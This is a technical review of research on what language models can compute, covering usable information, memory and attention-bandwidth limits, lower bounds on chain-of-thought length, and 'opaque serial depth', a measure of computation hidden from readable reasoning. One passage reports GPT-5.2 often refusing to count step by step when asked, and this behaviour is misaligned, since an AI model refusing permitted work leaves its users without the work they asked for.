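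Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, measure usable information by training a model on the task twice, once with the real inputs and once with empty ones, and comparing the probabilities that the two versions give to the correct label. If the probability rises from 1/3 without the input to 0.9 with it, that example has log₂(0.9 ÷ (1/3)), or about 1.4, bits of usable information. A negative value means that the model gave the correct label a higher probability without the input.

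In a test of four small language models on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, the models that extracted more usable information were also more accurate. Across three datasets, predictions began to go wrong when usable information fell to about 0.5 bits. The datasets agree partly because of arithmetic. With three equally common labels, a model is certain to choose the correct one once it gives that label a probability above one half, which corresponds to 0.58 bits.

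The per-example values might help with forecasts if they carried over from old models to new ones. Correlations between different models' values were above 0.80 on the sentence-pair task, but only 0.40 to 0.65 on judging whether a sentence is grammatical. Old models can therefore indicate which examples will be difficult, though less reliably on some tasks.

*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) still uses the 2020 definition, because that definition puts different comparisons on a common scale of bits. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) go further and separate data that only appears random to a limited observer, such as the output of a good pseudorandom generator, from structure that the observer can learn, which they call *epiplexity*. A rough estimate of epiplexity is the area under a model's training loss curve and above its final loss. Simple deterministic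 rules can increase both apparent randomness and epiplexity. For instance, the rules of a simulated world may be short, but they can produce recurring objects that a limited observer can learn about. Epiplexity correlates with how well training transfers to new tasks, but Finzi and colleagues stress that it does not indicate whether the learned structure is relevant to a particular task.

### Why the model's own entropy is a different quantity

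The entropy of a model's next-token probabilities is not a reliable substitute for usable information, although developers can calculate it while the model runs. Usable information depends on the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, and token entropy ignores which answer is correct. Suppose an object could be in five places, and a model gives 99% probability to a wrong one and splits the rest evenly among the other four. Its token entropy is 0.1 bits, while its loss on the correct answer is 8.6 bits. Conversely, a model that follows a request for a random digit should have a token entropy of 3.3 bits, although the task is trivial.

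Gamal Eldin (2026), in *Descriptive versus Regulatory Uncertainty in Bounded Predictive Systems*, measured token entropy and accuracy for GPT-4o-mini on three levels of mathematics problems, with 1,000 problems at each level. Accuracy fell from 95% to 82% and then 62%, while average token entropy barely changed (0.25, 0.24 and 0.27 bits). The result shows that average token entropy can be a poor measure of how difficult a set of problems is. It does not support Gamal Eldin's stronger conclusion that token entropy cannot reveal unreliable answers at all, because entropy could still differ between right and wrong answers within a level, or at a few decisive tokens.

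Herrmann, Csordás and Schmidhuber make a similar point about next-token loss in *Measuring In-Context Computation Complexity via Hidden State Prediction*. The loss may be low because the text is trivial, or high because the text contains unpredictable details that do not matter. They instead measure how well a model can predict its own later internal states. This measure tracked the complexity of mathematical problems better and helped predict whether a chain of reasoning was correct. Like token entropy, it is available only after the model has run.

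### What a fixed memory cannot copy

Counting bits gives a firm limit when a model has lost the information it needs. State-space models such as Mamba keep only a fixed-size summary of what they have read. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) proved in *Repeat After Me* that such a model cannot copy arbitrarily long strings.

Suppose a model reads a string of L tokens, each chosen at random from a vocabulary of D tokens, and then has to repeat it. Its output depends only on its memory of M bits, which has 2^M possible states, so the model can produce at most 2^M different copies. There are D^L possible strings, so its accuracy is at most 2^M/D^L. The state size of the task is L log₂ D bits. If this exceeds M by more than one bit, the model fails on more than half of all strings.

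This limit is a true capability cliff, because each additional token divides the ceiling by D, the vocabulary size. Jelassi and colleagues give the example of a memory of 1,000 numbers with 32 bits each and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. This memory can hold 2,050 random tokens, but at 2,051 the best possible accuracy is about 1 in 40,000. The Fano-style ceiling falls more slowly because it limits only the average information in the output, so a model could use 400 bits on half of the questions and none on the others, and still get about half right.

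A transformer keeps a record of every token it has read, so its memory grows with the text. Jelassi and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer can copy random strings almost perfectly even if its size grows only with the logarithm of their length. It copies by finding the earlier occurrence of the last few tokens it wrote, then writing the token that came next. Repeated passages can make this method copy from the wrong place. In a transformer they trained to copy, accuracy began to fall when the string contained two identical passages of five or more tokens, which suggests the model had learned this method.

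The difference also appears in models trained on ordinary text. The researchers compared Pythia, a family of transformers, with Mamba models of similar sizes. In one test, each model read an invented phone book and had to give one person's number. With 70 or more entries, the smallest transformer, with 410 million parameters, did better than the largest Mamba model, with 2.8 billion. When the models had to copy text whose words had been shuffled, the largest Mamba model scored zero at 300 tokens.

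However, the large Mamba models failed on sequences short enough to fit in their memories. The theorem gives a length beyond which failure is certain, but a trained model may fail at much shorter lengths.

State size still explained a difference in accuracy that length alone could not. In another experiment, small models had to find a short sequence in a string and write what followed it. When the sequence came after the string, models with fixed memories did badly on strings longer than those in training. When it came first, they didn't need to remember the whole string, and their accuracy stayed perfect. Both versions used the same string and question, so the difference in state size came only from their order.

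### The bandwidth model

Running out of memory is less of a problem for transformers because attention can return to any earlier token. In *Lost in Transmission*, Schnabel, Tomlinson and colleagues (2025) propose that transformers are limited instead by how much information attention can move accurately. They call this amount *effective bandwidth* and study it with a simplified machine, the bounded attention prefix oracle (BAPO).

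The BAPO model cuts the input at an arbitrary point into a prefix and a suffix. One component reads only the prefix and writes a summary of *a* bits. This reflects how a chatbot's model can use only earlier tokens when it processes each token. A second component reads the suffix and selects tokens of the prefix to retrieve, evaluating each one separately. If it selects more than *b* tokens, only *b* of them arrive, and the machine has no control over which. A third component answers from the summary, the retrieved tokens and the suffix. All three may do unlimited computation, but they must succeed wherever the cut falls. A task is *BAPO-easy* if fixed values of *a* and *b* are enough for inputs of every length, and *BAPO-hard* otherwise.

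Looking up an entry in a list is easy. Suppose the input is a list of numbers followed by a position, such as 57. If the 57th entry is in the prefix, the machine can read the position in the suffix and retrieve that one token. It needs no summary, so a = 0 and b = 1 work for a list of any length.

A machine that reads a string from left to right needs more memory for longer strings to decide whether they contain more ones than zeros. Suppose a seven-bit string is cut after the fourth bit, and the machine keeps only a summary of the prefix. If the suffix is 100, the prefix 1110 gives a majority of ones but 1100 does not, so the two prefixes need different summaries. Longer strings cut just past the middle have more possible counts of ones in the prefix, and the machine must distinguish them all. If the summary can take fewer values than there are counts, two prefixes with different counts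 must share a value. Some suffix then requires different answers for those prefixes, and the machine will get one of them wrong.

Retrieving tokens hardly helps. Schnabel and colleagues proved that the summary must grow in proportion to log n, even if the machine can retrieve almost as many tokens as the string contains. In the proof, they construct prefixes that share enough tokens to use up all the retrievals, so the retrieved tokens are identical too.

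| Task | Summary | Retrieved tokens | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the entry at a given position | None | 1 | Easy |
| Check whether two lists are identical | 1 bit | 1 | Easy |
| Follow rearrangements of five objects | 7 bits | None | Easy |
| Decide whether ones outnumber zeros among n bits | About log₂ n bits | None | Hard |
| Decide whether a path connects two points | At least one of the two must grow with the number of links | | Hard |

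This classification differs sharply from the one based on circuits. The five-object task is NC¹-complete, but a summary only has to specify one of 120 arrangements. Counting ones is BAPO-hard, even though it takes only a single threshold gate.

Schnabel and colleagues tested six models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on inputs with n from 6 to 200. Each model answered 100 questions of each type and size, without writing any reasoning. Most models did well on the easy tasks at every size. On the three main hard tasks (majority, paths, and finding two numbers that sum to zero with a third), accuracy dropped as the input grew, and at n = 200 no model did better than guessing. Larger models did better than smaller ones, but their accuracy also fell.

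The pattern held for more practical tasks. The models were good at finding the one negative review in a collection of hotel reviews, which resembles looking up an entry. They were much worse at deciding whether most of the reviews were positive and at following a variable through a series of assignments in Python code.

Writing out reasoning helps, as the theory predicts. Schnabel and colleagues proved that a machine that can read back its own output needs only a two-bit summary and three retrieved tokens to solve any problem a computer can decide, though it may take an impractical number of steps. A chain of thought of about 250 words improved the six models only modestly. Two models trained for reasoning, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had no such length limit and did very well on the hard tasks, often after thousands of reasoning tokens. Forecasts based on BAPO hardness therefore apply mainly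 to models that must answer at once or with little reasoning.

Even there, bandwidth cannot be the whole explanation. The count of ones in a 200-bit input fits in eight bits, only one more than the five-object task needs at any length. A transformer passes thousands of numbers between tokens, so nothing in the theorem prevents it from passing eight bits. The idea that effective bandwidth is a small constant is a conjecture based on the failures themselves, and Schnabel and colleagues do not know what causes this limit. They also give no value of a or b for any model, so the theory can be used to rank tasks but not to predict the input size at which accuracy will collapse.

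A low bandwidth requirement does not guarantee success either. Combining two rearrangements of five objects is BAPO-easy, yet Qwen3.8-27B nearly always failed at it in Lee's test without visible reasoning. Schnabel and colleagues found that models did poorly at another BAPO-easy task, determining whether two rows of zeros and ones both had a 1 in the same place. They attribute this to how models represent positions, and they tested a version with lists of numbers to support that explanation. They note that the theory also leaves out errors caused by how a model splits text into tokens.

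### Likely and unlikely answers

Two versions of a task can have the same state size, depth and bandwidth but differ greatly in difficulty because the answer to one is more probable text than the answer to the other. McCoy, Yao and colleagues predicted this effect in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*. Language models learn mostly by predicting the next word of Internet text, so the researchers expected them to be biased towards probable text even on tasks where probability should not matter.

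One test used a cipher that moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Decoding takes the same steps whatever the message is, yet GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when they were likely sentences and only 13% when they were unlikely. When reversing a list of words, it was 97% accurate if the result was a likely sentence and 53% accurate if it was not. Accuracy also depended on how common the task was. GPT-4 translated 42% of sentences correctly into the usual form of Pig Latin, a word game, but only 23% into a rare variant.

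These results come from older models that mostly answered without writing out their reasoning. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to reason before answering. The model did much better overall, but its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely. It also tended to use more reasoning tokens when the answer was unlikely.

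It mattered much less than before how common a task was. On the original tests, o1-preview did about equally well on common and rare variants. A difference returned when the researchers made the tasks harder. For example, when the words to be sorted all began with the same letter, sorting them into reverse alphabetical order was harder for the model than sorting them into alphabetical order.

*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) found a related effect in GPT-4o. When the model had to answer without reasoning, it handled a shift of three letters much better for English words than for nonsense words.

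A forecaster could allow for this effect by using an older language model to estimate how likely the correct answers are as text. That would help identify the harder examples, but not a point where accuracy drops sharply. McCoy and colleagues claim only that unlikely answers are harder for language models, not that any of these tasks is impossible for them.

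## Proofs about how much written reasoning a task needs

The limits on a single forward pass no longer apply once a model can write text and read it back. But a task that is impossible in one pass may need anywhere from a few words of reasoning to millions, so theorists have looked for the minimum number of tokens that particular tasks require. Other researchers have calculated how much a model can compute before it has to write anything.

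### How a written token adds depth

Within a forward pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so a result in the last layer can reach the first only if the model writes it as a token and reads it in the next pass. A model with 32 layers that writes 1,000 tokens can therefore pass its results through up to 32,000 layers in sequence. In the five-object task, it can write down the current order after every rearrangement, then compute the next order from that one and a single rearrangement.

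Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved that a transformer can carry out t steps of a Turing machine by writing t tokens. A Turing machine is a theoretical computer with a head that moves along a tape one cell at a time, reading and writing symbols. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) outlines the usual construction, in which the tokens record the machine's state, what it writes and how its head moves. To carry out the next step, the model adds up all earlier movements to find the head's current cell, then looks up the head's last visit there to find which symbol the cell contains.

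This lookup is awkward because attention computes averages instead of sums. If the head is at cell p, the model obtains p/i at token i, but p/j at an earlier token j where the head was at the same cell. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this with layer normalisation, a standard transformer operation that rescales a vector to a fixed length. For a given cell p, the vector (p/i, 1/i, −p/i, −1/i) points in the same direction whatever the value of i, so rescaling gives the same result at every token where the head is at p, and a different result for any other cell.

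### How the benefit grows with length

A very short chain of thought adds almost nothing to what a transformer can compute. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved that a fixed-depth transformer that writes about log n tokens, for an input of length n, can still solve only problems in AC⁰ with constant precision, or TC⁰ with logarithmic precision. This is because a shallow circuit can check all the possible texts at once and select the one that the model would have written. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are n^(log₂ V) texts of length log₂ n, which is only polynomial in n.

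With about n tokens, a transformer can handle any task that has a fixed, finite set of states, including the one with five objects. Merrill and Sabharwal's results imply that about n² tokens are enough to decide whether a path connects two points in a network. With a number of tokens polynomial in n, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, those an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Li and colleagues showed that T tokens are enough to evaluate any circuit with T gates, because the model can write the gates' outputs one after another.

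These results also set a minimum number of tokens for some problems, because an ordinary computer can run the transformer. Writing t tokens for an input of length n takes roughly t² + n² steps on a Turing machine, ignoring logarithmic factors, so a problem that needs more time than this needs more than t tokens. A polynomial number of tokens therefore isn't enough for 3-SAT unless P equals NP. For problems that computers solve quickly, this argument gives almost no useful minimum.

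*A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proves that even slightly longer reasoning makes more problems solvable. For any reasonable budget r(n) of at least n tokens and any ε above zero, some problems are solvable with about r(n)^(1+ε) tokens but not with any fixed multiple of r(n).

Earlier results showed that t⁹ tokens of reasoning can solve problems that t tokens cannot. This follows because a Turing machine can reproduce t tokens of reasoning in at most about t³ steps, a transformer can reproduce t³ machine steps with t³ tokens, and a classical theorem states that machines with more time can solve more problems. Le and colleagues narrowed the gap by padding inputs with blank symbols, which makes the same number of tokens a smaller power of the input length n. If n^1.01 tokens solved no more problems than n tokens, padding would show that n^1.02 tokens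 solved no more than n^1.01. Repeating the argument up to n⁹ would contradict the earlier result. The proof shows that problems needing the extra tokens exist but doesn't identify a natural one, so a forecaster cannot use it to set a token budget for a given task.

### Minimum lengths for particular tasks

Two papers use simplified models of attention to prove lower bounds on the written reasoning that specific tasks need. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) assumes that each attention head reads only the position with the highest score. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) uses the bandwidth model, BAPO, in a version that writes one token at a time.

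The proof for parity is an example of the first method. Amiri and colleagues prove that fixing a small share of the input bits in the right way draws the heads' attention to them. Each internal value in the transformer then depends on at most c of the remaining bits, where c does not grow with the input's length. If the model has L layers of H heads and writes g tokens, fixing about c × H × L × g more bits determines everything it writes, including the answer. If g grows more slowly than the input, some bits are still free. Flipping one of them changes the parity but not the model's answer, so the model must be wrong on some input. The number of tokens must therefore grow at least in proportion to the number of bits.

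Tomlinson and colleagues extend the single-pass bandwidth proofs to every step of the reasoning. Whenever the reasoning is too short, they can construct pairs of inputs that need different answers but lead the model to write the same text.

| Task | Simplified attention | Proven minimum | Best construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of N bits | One position per head | N | N |
| Middle digit of the product of two N-digit binary numbers | One position per head | N | N log N |
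| Median of N numbers | One position per head | N | N |
| Path in a network of V points and E links | One position per head | E log V | E log V |
| Majority of n bits | Bandwidth | n | n log n |
| Two of n numbers that sum to zero with the last | Bandwidth | n | n |
| Path in a network of n points and m links | Bandwidth | m | n² |

The table's entries omit constant factors. The two minimums for paths are closer than they look, because Amiri and colleagues write each point as about log V binary digits, while Tomlinson and colleagues use one token per link. In both cases, the reasoning must grow in proportion to the input.

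Some hard tasks need less writing than this. Suppose each entry in a list of n gives the position of another entry, and the model has to follow k of these pointers. This task is BAPO-hard if k grows with n, but k tokens are enough however long the list is, so the amount of writing required depends on the compositional depth k rather than the input size.

The tokens also have to contain intermediate results. Amiri and colleagues proved that if the model writes only filler, such as a row of dots, before giving the parity, the number of tokens must grow faster than any polynomial.

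None of these bounds depends on an unproved conjecture, but they all assume simplified attention. Parity needs written reasoning under that assumption but none in the bandwidth model, where it is BAPO-easy. Majority takes only one threshold gate, and an ordinary attention head could in principle compute it by averaging the bits. Amiri and colleagues leave open whether a more realistic transformer could learn to solve their tasks with much shorter reasoning. The bounds also apply to the worst input of each length, so typical inputs may need less reasoning.

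The bandwidth model is too powerful in another way. Once it can write, it can copy out the whole input and then solve any problem, even one that no computer can solve. Tomlinson and colleagues had to add a restriction to get realistic constructions.

### A token budget for one task

For the task of finding two numbers in a list that sum to zero with the last one, the minimum amount of written reasoning and the amount used by the best construction both grow in proportion to n, the length of the list. For example, the list might be 3, 8, 4, 6, 1, with sums taken modulo 10 so that only the last digit matters. The model goes through the numbers and writes the partner each one would need. For 3, the partner is 6, because 3 + 6 + 1 = 10. Attention can easily check whether a 6 occurs elsewhere in the list, and here it does. In the worst case, the model has to write a partner for nearly every number.

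Tomlinson and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 this task with up to 101 numbers, using 500 lists of each length. With hidden reasoning switched off, the model's accuracy soon fell to chance as the lists grew. When they asked it to reason visibly in exactly 50 or 100 words, accuracy improved but still fell on longer lists. With 200 words, accuracy was close to perfect on lists of 101 numbers.

A list of 101 numbers therefore needs between 100 and 200 words of reasoning, or one to two words per number. If the requirement grows in proportion to the list, 1,000 numbers need 1,000 to 2,000 words, and a fixed limit of 200 words should begin to fail between 101 and about 200 numbers. Tomlinson and colleagues did not test this.

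Models often use far more reasoning tokens than the minimum. Gemini 2.5 Pro used 8,000 to 9,000 for a list of 101 numbers, or 80 to 90 per number. At that rate, it would reach its reasoning budget of 32,768 tokens at around 370 to 410 numbers. A more concise model could solve much longer lists within the same budget. The proof gives the growth rate, but finding the constant requires testing the model, because nobody knows the effective bandwidth of a real transformer.

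The results for the other tasks also fit the theory. GPT-5.2's hidden reasoning grew roughly in proportion to input size on all three hard tasks, and its accuracy was nearly perfect. On BAPO-easy tasks such as finding the largest number, the model used far fewer tokens, and the amount often levelled off.

However, a model may not use a short method even when one exists. When Tomlinson and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to count ones visibly, it often refused to go step by step or jumped to a wrong total. This made its accuracy on majority poor, although it did very well on the same task with hidden reasoning.

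### How much a model can compute without writing

Opaque serial depth measures this unwritten computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define it using the depth of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function as the model. Finding that circuit is usually infeasible, but any circuit that computes the function gives an upper bound on the depth, and the model's code describes such a circuit.

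The calculation of the bound counts each addition, multiplication or function of a single number as one operation, and operations that can happen at the same time count once. For example, the smallest Gemma 3 model represents each token by 1,152 numbers. Multiplying all of them by weights counts as one operation, and adding the products in pairs takes 11 rounds, so this weighted sum has a depth of 12.

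That model has 26 layers. In 22 of them, attention covers only the latest 512 tokens, and each of these layers has a depth of 169. In the other four, attention covers the whole text, and each has a depth of 181 at the maximum length of 32,768 tokens. The depths of the layers add up to 4,442, and the steps before and after them bring the total to 4,490. Doubling the length of the text adds only eight to this total.

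| Gemma 3 model | Layers | Upper bound on opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 26 | 4,490 |
| 4B | 34 | 6,206 |
| 12B | 48 | 8,754 |
| 27B | 62 | 11,662 |

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a program that takes seconds to calculate a bound, though its results for these models are about 28% higher than those calculated by hand. They used it to suggest that mixture-of-experts models, which run only part of their network for each token, tend to have lower depth. The evidence is weak because their mixture-of-experts example had 28 layers and a text of 512 tokens, while the comparison model had 48 layers and a much longer text. In later figures for Gemma 4, the mixture-of-experts model has a bound of 21,235, compared with 13,750 for the larger standard model.

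### What counts as readable

The depth of some newer designs depends almost entirely on which intermediate states count as readable. DiffusionGemma, which Google released in 2026, starts with a block of random tokens and repeatedly revises the whole block. Between revisions, it passes on the current tokens and, for each position, a list of numbers that blends the likely tokens.

Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) calculated DiffusionGemma's depth both ways in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*. If the blended lists are unreadable, the longest path runs through all 48 revisions and the bound is 608,016, or 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model. If the lists are readable, the bound is 23,571, only 1.1 times that of the Gemma 4 model. The first figure is a worst case, since DiffusionGemma usually stops after 12 to 16 revisions.

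To test whether the lists contained anything people could not read, Engels and colleagues cut each one to its eight most likely tokens. Scores on coding, mathematics and science tests did not fall. The result was the same when they kept only tokens with a probability above 3%, most of which were guesses at the final text at or near that position. This supports the lower figure for DiffusionGemma, but they warn that differently trained models could be much less readable.

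### A depth that developers can know before training

Testing whether a state is readable requires a finished model. Sheffield and colleagues, at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, avoid this requirement with a version of depth called NLS depth, short for "natural-language-rooted node"-separated depth. A state counts as readable if pre-training taught the model to produce human-understandable output there, such as text, code or images. It no longer counts if developers have since added other kinds of output or directly modified the model to treat its tokens as a different kind of data. Ordinary later training does not affect the result, even if it makes the reasoning hard to follow. By this standard, DiffusionGemma has high depth, regardless of what tests of its blended lists show.

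For a standard transformer with L layers, d numbers per token and a text of S tokens, NLS depth is roughly

L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17).

With 80 layers, 8,192 numbers per token and 131,072 tokens of text, this gives 80 × (52 + 17 + 17), or 6,880. Doubling the length of the text adds 80, doubling the numbers per token adds 320, and doubling the layers adds 6,880, so NLS depth follows layer count closely.

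Depth has grown slowly because developers have mostly extended the written reasoning instead. Sheffield and colleagues found no open model with text-based reasoning that had a depth above 17,000. The depths of unpublished architectures are uncertain, but they quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depths of the company's frontier models, including Astra, are within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

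Other designs could increase depth abruptly. In a latent-reasoning model, which feeds internal numbers back into itself instead of words, each step adds the depth of a full pass, so 1,000 steps multiply the depth by 1,000. A looped transformer, which runs its layers several times for each token, multiplies depth by the number of loops. Mamba's depth rises only moderately, because a circuit can compute its running summary in parallel.

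NLS depth also has flaws. Sheffield and colleagues say that DeepSeek-V4-Pro's figure is misleadingly high because it comes from long sequences of operations that do very little computation. NLS depths are also not comparable with the numbers from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, because Sheffield and colleagues allow each gate to compute any function of two 32-bit numbers. This reduces the bound for the layers of the smallest Gemma 3 model from 4,442 to 1,922.

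### Comparing the task with the model

Predicting failure wherever a task's depth exceeds a model's rarely works, as the five-object task shows. An arrangement fits in seven bits, so one gate of the Redwood kind can merge two rearrangements. A list of 1,000 rearrangements takes 999 gates in sequence if the circuit merges them one at a time, or ten in sequence if it merges them in pairs. Both are below the bound of 1,922 for a very small model, so depth does not rule out success with either method. Yet Qwen3.8-27B, a much larger model, nearly always failed at two rearrangements in Lee's test without visible reasoning.

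Proving that a model must fail at a task requires showing that the task's minimum depth exceeds the model's maximum depth. An answer that depends on N inputs needs at least log₂ N rounds of two-input gates, but this is only 20 rounds for a million inputs. Proving that a practical task needs thousands of rounds is far beyond current methods. The model's figure is also only an upper bound, and training doesn't change it, so it doesn't show which computations the model has learned.

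The comparison is more useful for predicting how a design change will affect a model. If a developer replaces written reasoning with 1,000 latent steps, the model no longer has to write out long computations. A model with a fixed token budget and no tools should fail on any task whose required reasoning grows with the input, once inputs are long enough. Finding the length at which it fails still requires measuring the trained model. Sheffield and colleagues recommend using NLS depth alongside direct tests of what models can do without written reasoning.

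## Tests of the theories on small models trained from scratch

The proofs described so far concern what a transformer can compute with the right weights. To find out whether training reaches those weights, researchers train small transformers from scratch on a single task, so that they control everything the model has seen. They often test *length generalization* by training a model on short inputs and checking whether it still answers correctly on longer ones.

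### The Chomsky hierarchy

An early large test used the Chomsky hierarchy, a classification from the 1950s that ranks formal languages by the memory a machine needs to recognise them. Regular languages need only a fixed amount of memory. Context-free languages also need a stack, where the machine can read only the top entry, and context-sensitive languages need a tape that it can read anywhere. In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022) trained 20,910 networks on 15 tasks from these levels. The training inputs had up to 40 symbols, and the test inputs had 41 to 500.

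The hierarchy predicted the results for recurrent networks fairly well. A plain recurrent network solved all four regular tasks and no others, while networks with an added stack or tape solved many of the tasks higher in the hierarchy. Transformers did not fit this pattern. They solved only two tasks, one regular (comparing the first and last symbols of a string) and one context-sensitive (sorting). On parity, which requires only one bit of memory, their best score was 52%, barely better than guessing. A prediction that transformers would fail every task would have been correct for 13 of the 15.

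Delétang and colleagues suspected that the positional encoding caused the failures, because the numbers that mark each token's position take unfamiliar values on longer inputs. They tried five encodings, but the transformer still failed on the other 13 tasks with every one.

### Programs that only count

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021) looked for a measure based on the transformer itself. In *Thinking Like Transformers*, they designed a programming language called RASP whose operations imitate attention and layers. A RASP program for a task therefore gives a number of layers and attention heads that should be enough to solve it. Most of the transformers they trained at these sizes reached at least 99.5% accuracy. On most tasks, accuracy dropped clearly when they removed layers or heads.

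Andy Yang and David Chiang introduced a more restricted relative, C-RASP, in 2024. At each position i in the input, a C-RASP program keeps some true-or-false statements and some whole-number counts. Information moves between positions only through operations of the form

C(i) = #[j ≤ i : B(j)],

which is the number of positions up to i where the statement B is true. The program can add, subtract and compare counts, and combine statements with AND and NOT.

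For majority, a C-RASP program counts the ones and zeros, then checks at the last position whether there are at least as many ones as zeros. To check whether brackets match, a program counts the opening brackets, the closing brackets, and the positions at which the closing brackets so far outnumber the opening ones. It accepts a string if the first two counts are equal and the third is zero. The string "())(" has two of each bracket, but closing brackets outnumber opening ones after the third symbol, so the program rejects it. No C-RASP program computes parity, because comparing counts is not enough to determine whether an arbitrarily large count is odd.

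A transformer can do this counting with an attention head that weights every token so far equally, which yields the fraction of positions where B is true. Every C-RASP program therefore corresponds to a transformer that solves the same task.

*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) linked such programs to learning. It extends C-RASP with limited information about position, such as whether the previous symbol was an "a". Its theorem concerns an idealised learner that picks roughly the simplest transformer that is correct on all inputs up to length n/2. If the task has a program in this extended language, the chosen transformer is also correct on all inputs up to length n, once n is large enough. The proof does not specify how large n must be.

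They then trained real transformers on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on up to 150. Of 17 regular languages, they found programs for 13 and proved that the other four have none. The models generalized to longer inputs only on the 13 languages with programs. One of the languages they failed on requires deciding whether the last letter other than "e" in a string is a "b". Circuit classes could not have separated these cases, since all 17 languages are in TC⁰. But the languages came from a 2020 study that had already reported uneven results for transformers, so the theory was partly explaining failures that were already known.

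### Sensitivity

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, addressed learnability directly. Their measure is *average sensitivity*, the number of input bits that would change the answer if flipped, averaged over all inputs of length n:

as_n(f) = the average over x of the number of positions i where f(x) ≠ f(x with bit i flipped).

Flipping one bit of 000 or 111 doesn't change the majority. Each of the other six three-bit inputs has two bits that change the majority when flipped, so the average sensitivity of majority is 6 × 2 / 8, or 1.5. Parity has a sensitivity of 3, because flipping any of the three bits changes it. For 101 bits, the average sensitivity is about 8 for majority and 101 for parity, because the sensitivity of majority grows only with the square root of the length.

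Hahn and Rofin proved that if a function's sensitivity grows in proportion to input length, even tiny random changes to the weights of a transformer that computes it will substantially change its answers on long enough inputs. For parity, with +1 for even and −1 for odd, the average squared change in a wide transformer's output approaches at least about 1, which is the average squared error of a model that always answers 0. Training therefore has to set the weights very precisely for the model to work on long inputs.

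In experiments on strings of 4 to 30 bits, this fragility increased steadily with length for parity. It was orders of magnitude lower for majority and for a task that depends only on the first bit. It also stayed low for parity, even at about 300 bits, when the model wrote the running parity after every bit, so each answer depended only on the previous answer and the next bit.

The theorem has limits as a forecasting tool. It describes what happens as inputs grow ever longer and which solutions training must find, but not how training proceeds. It also covers transformers in which every token can draw on the whole text, and the models behind chatbots don't work this way.

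### Seven theories on the same tasks

Each of these studies mainly tested its own theory. In October 2026, Altabaa and colleagues compared seven theories on one set of 19 tasks and proved new results where a theory had no prediction yet. The seven were C-RASP, sensitivity, the circuit classes AC⁰ and TC⁰, the bandwidth model BAPO, Star-free, and massively parallel computation (MPC). Star-free covers transformers whose attention heads each read a single token. Such models can follow the order of events but cannot count in cycles, as parity requires. MPC treats a transformer as a network of machines with small memories that exchange messages in rounds. It classes a task as easy if a fixed number of rounds is enough at every input size.

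The tasks included computing functions of a bit string, looking up entries by position, adding binary numbers, matching brackets and finding paths in a network. Some had several versions. For example, the four bracket tasks used one or two types of bracket, with or without a limit on nesting depth.

The researchers ran three tests:

- **Learning.** They trained a four-layer transformer for each task and input size n, from 8 to 256, using between 256 and 65,536 examples. They tested it on new examples of the same size.
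- **Longer inputs.** They trained models on sizes 8 to 32 and tested them on sizes up to 256, with 27 combinations of model size and positional encoding.
- **Pretrained models.** They gave the tasks to GPT-5, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash at sizes up to 128. Each prompt contained three solved examples, and reasoning was off.

To compare tasks with different chances of a lucky guess, they converted accuracy a into (a − b)/(1 − b), where b is the best accuracy possible from always giving the same answer. A task counted as easy if this score was at least 90% at the largest size, which means 95% accuracy on a question with two equally likely answers. The grading was generous because one successful model was enough. In the learning test, for instance, that model could come from any of five training runs with any number of examples.

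The table below gives the number of tasks on which each theory's prediction matched the result. For comparison, the last row, calculated from the same results, gives the number of matches from predicting "hard" every time.

| Theory | Learning (19 tasks) | Longer inputs (16 tasks) | Pretrained models (17 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-RASP | 16 | 13 | 12 |
| Star-free | 15 | 10 | 11 |
| AC⁰ | 12 | 8 | 8 |
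| BAPO | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| TC⁰ | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| MPC | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Sensitivity (where it applies) | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 7 |
| Always "hard" | 11 | 10 | 15 |

### The constant guess

On pretrained models, always guessing "hard" beats every theory. At the largest size, the models solved only two of the 17 tasks, which were checking for a particular bit in a string and checking whether a network contains a particular link. C-RASP, the best theory, predicted that five of the 17 would be easy, and the models solved one of those five.

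Three of C-RASP's four mistaken "easy" predictions were on bracket tasks, which required the models to list every symbol that could legally come next at each point in the string. Altabaa and colleagues think this answer format probably caused GPT-5's failures on brackets when reasoning was on, and it may also have lowered the scores with reasoning off. Without the four bracket tasks, C-RASP and the constant guess tie at 11 correct predictions out of 13.

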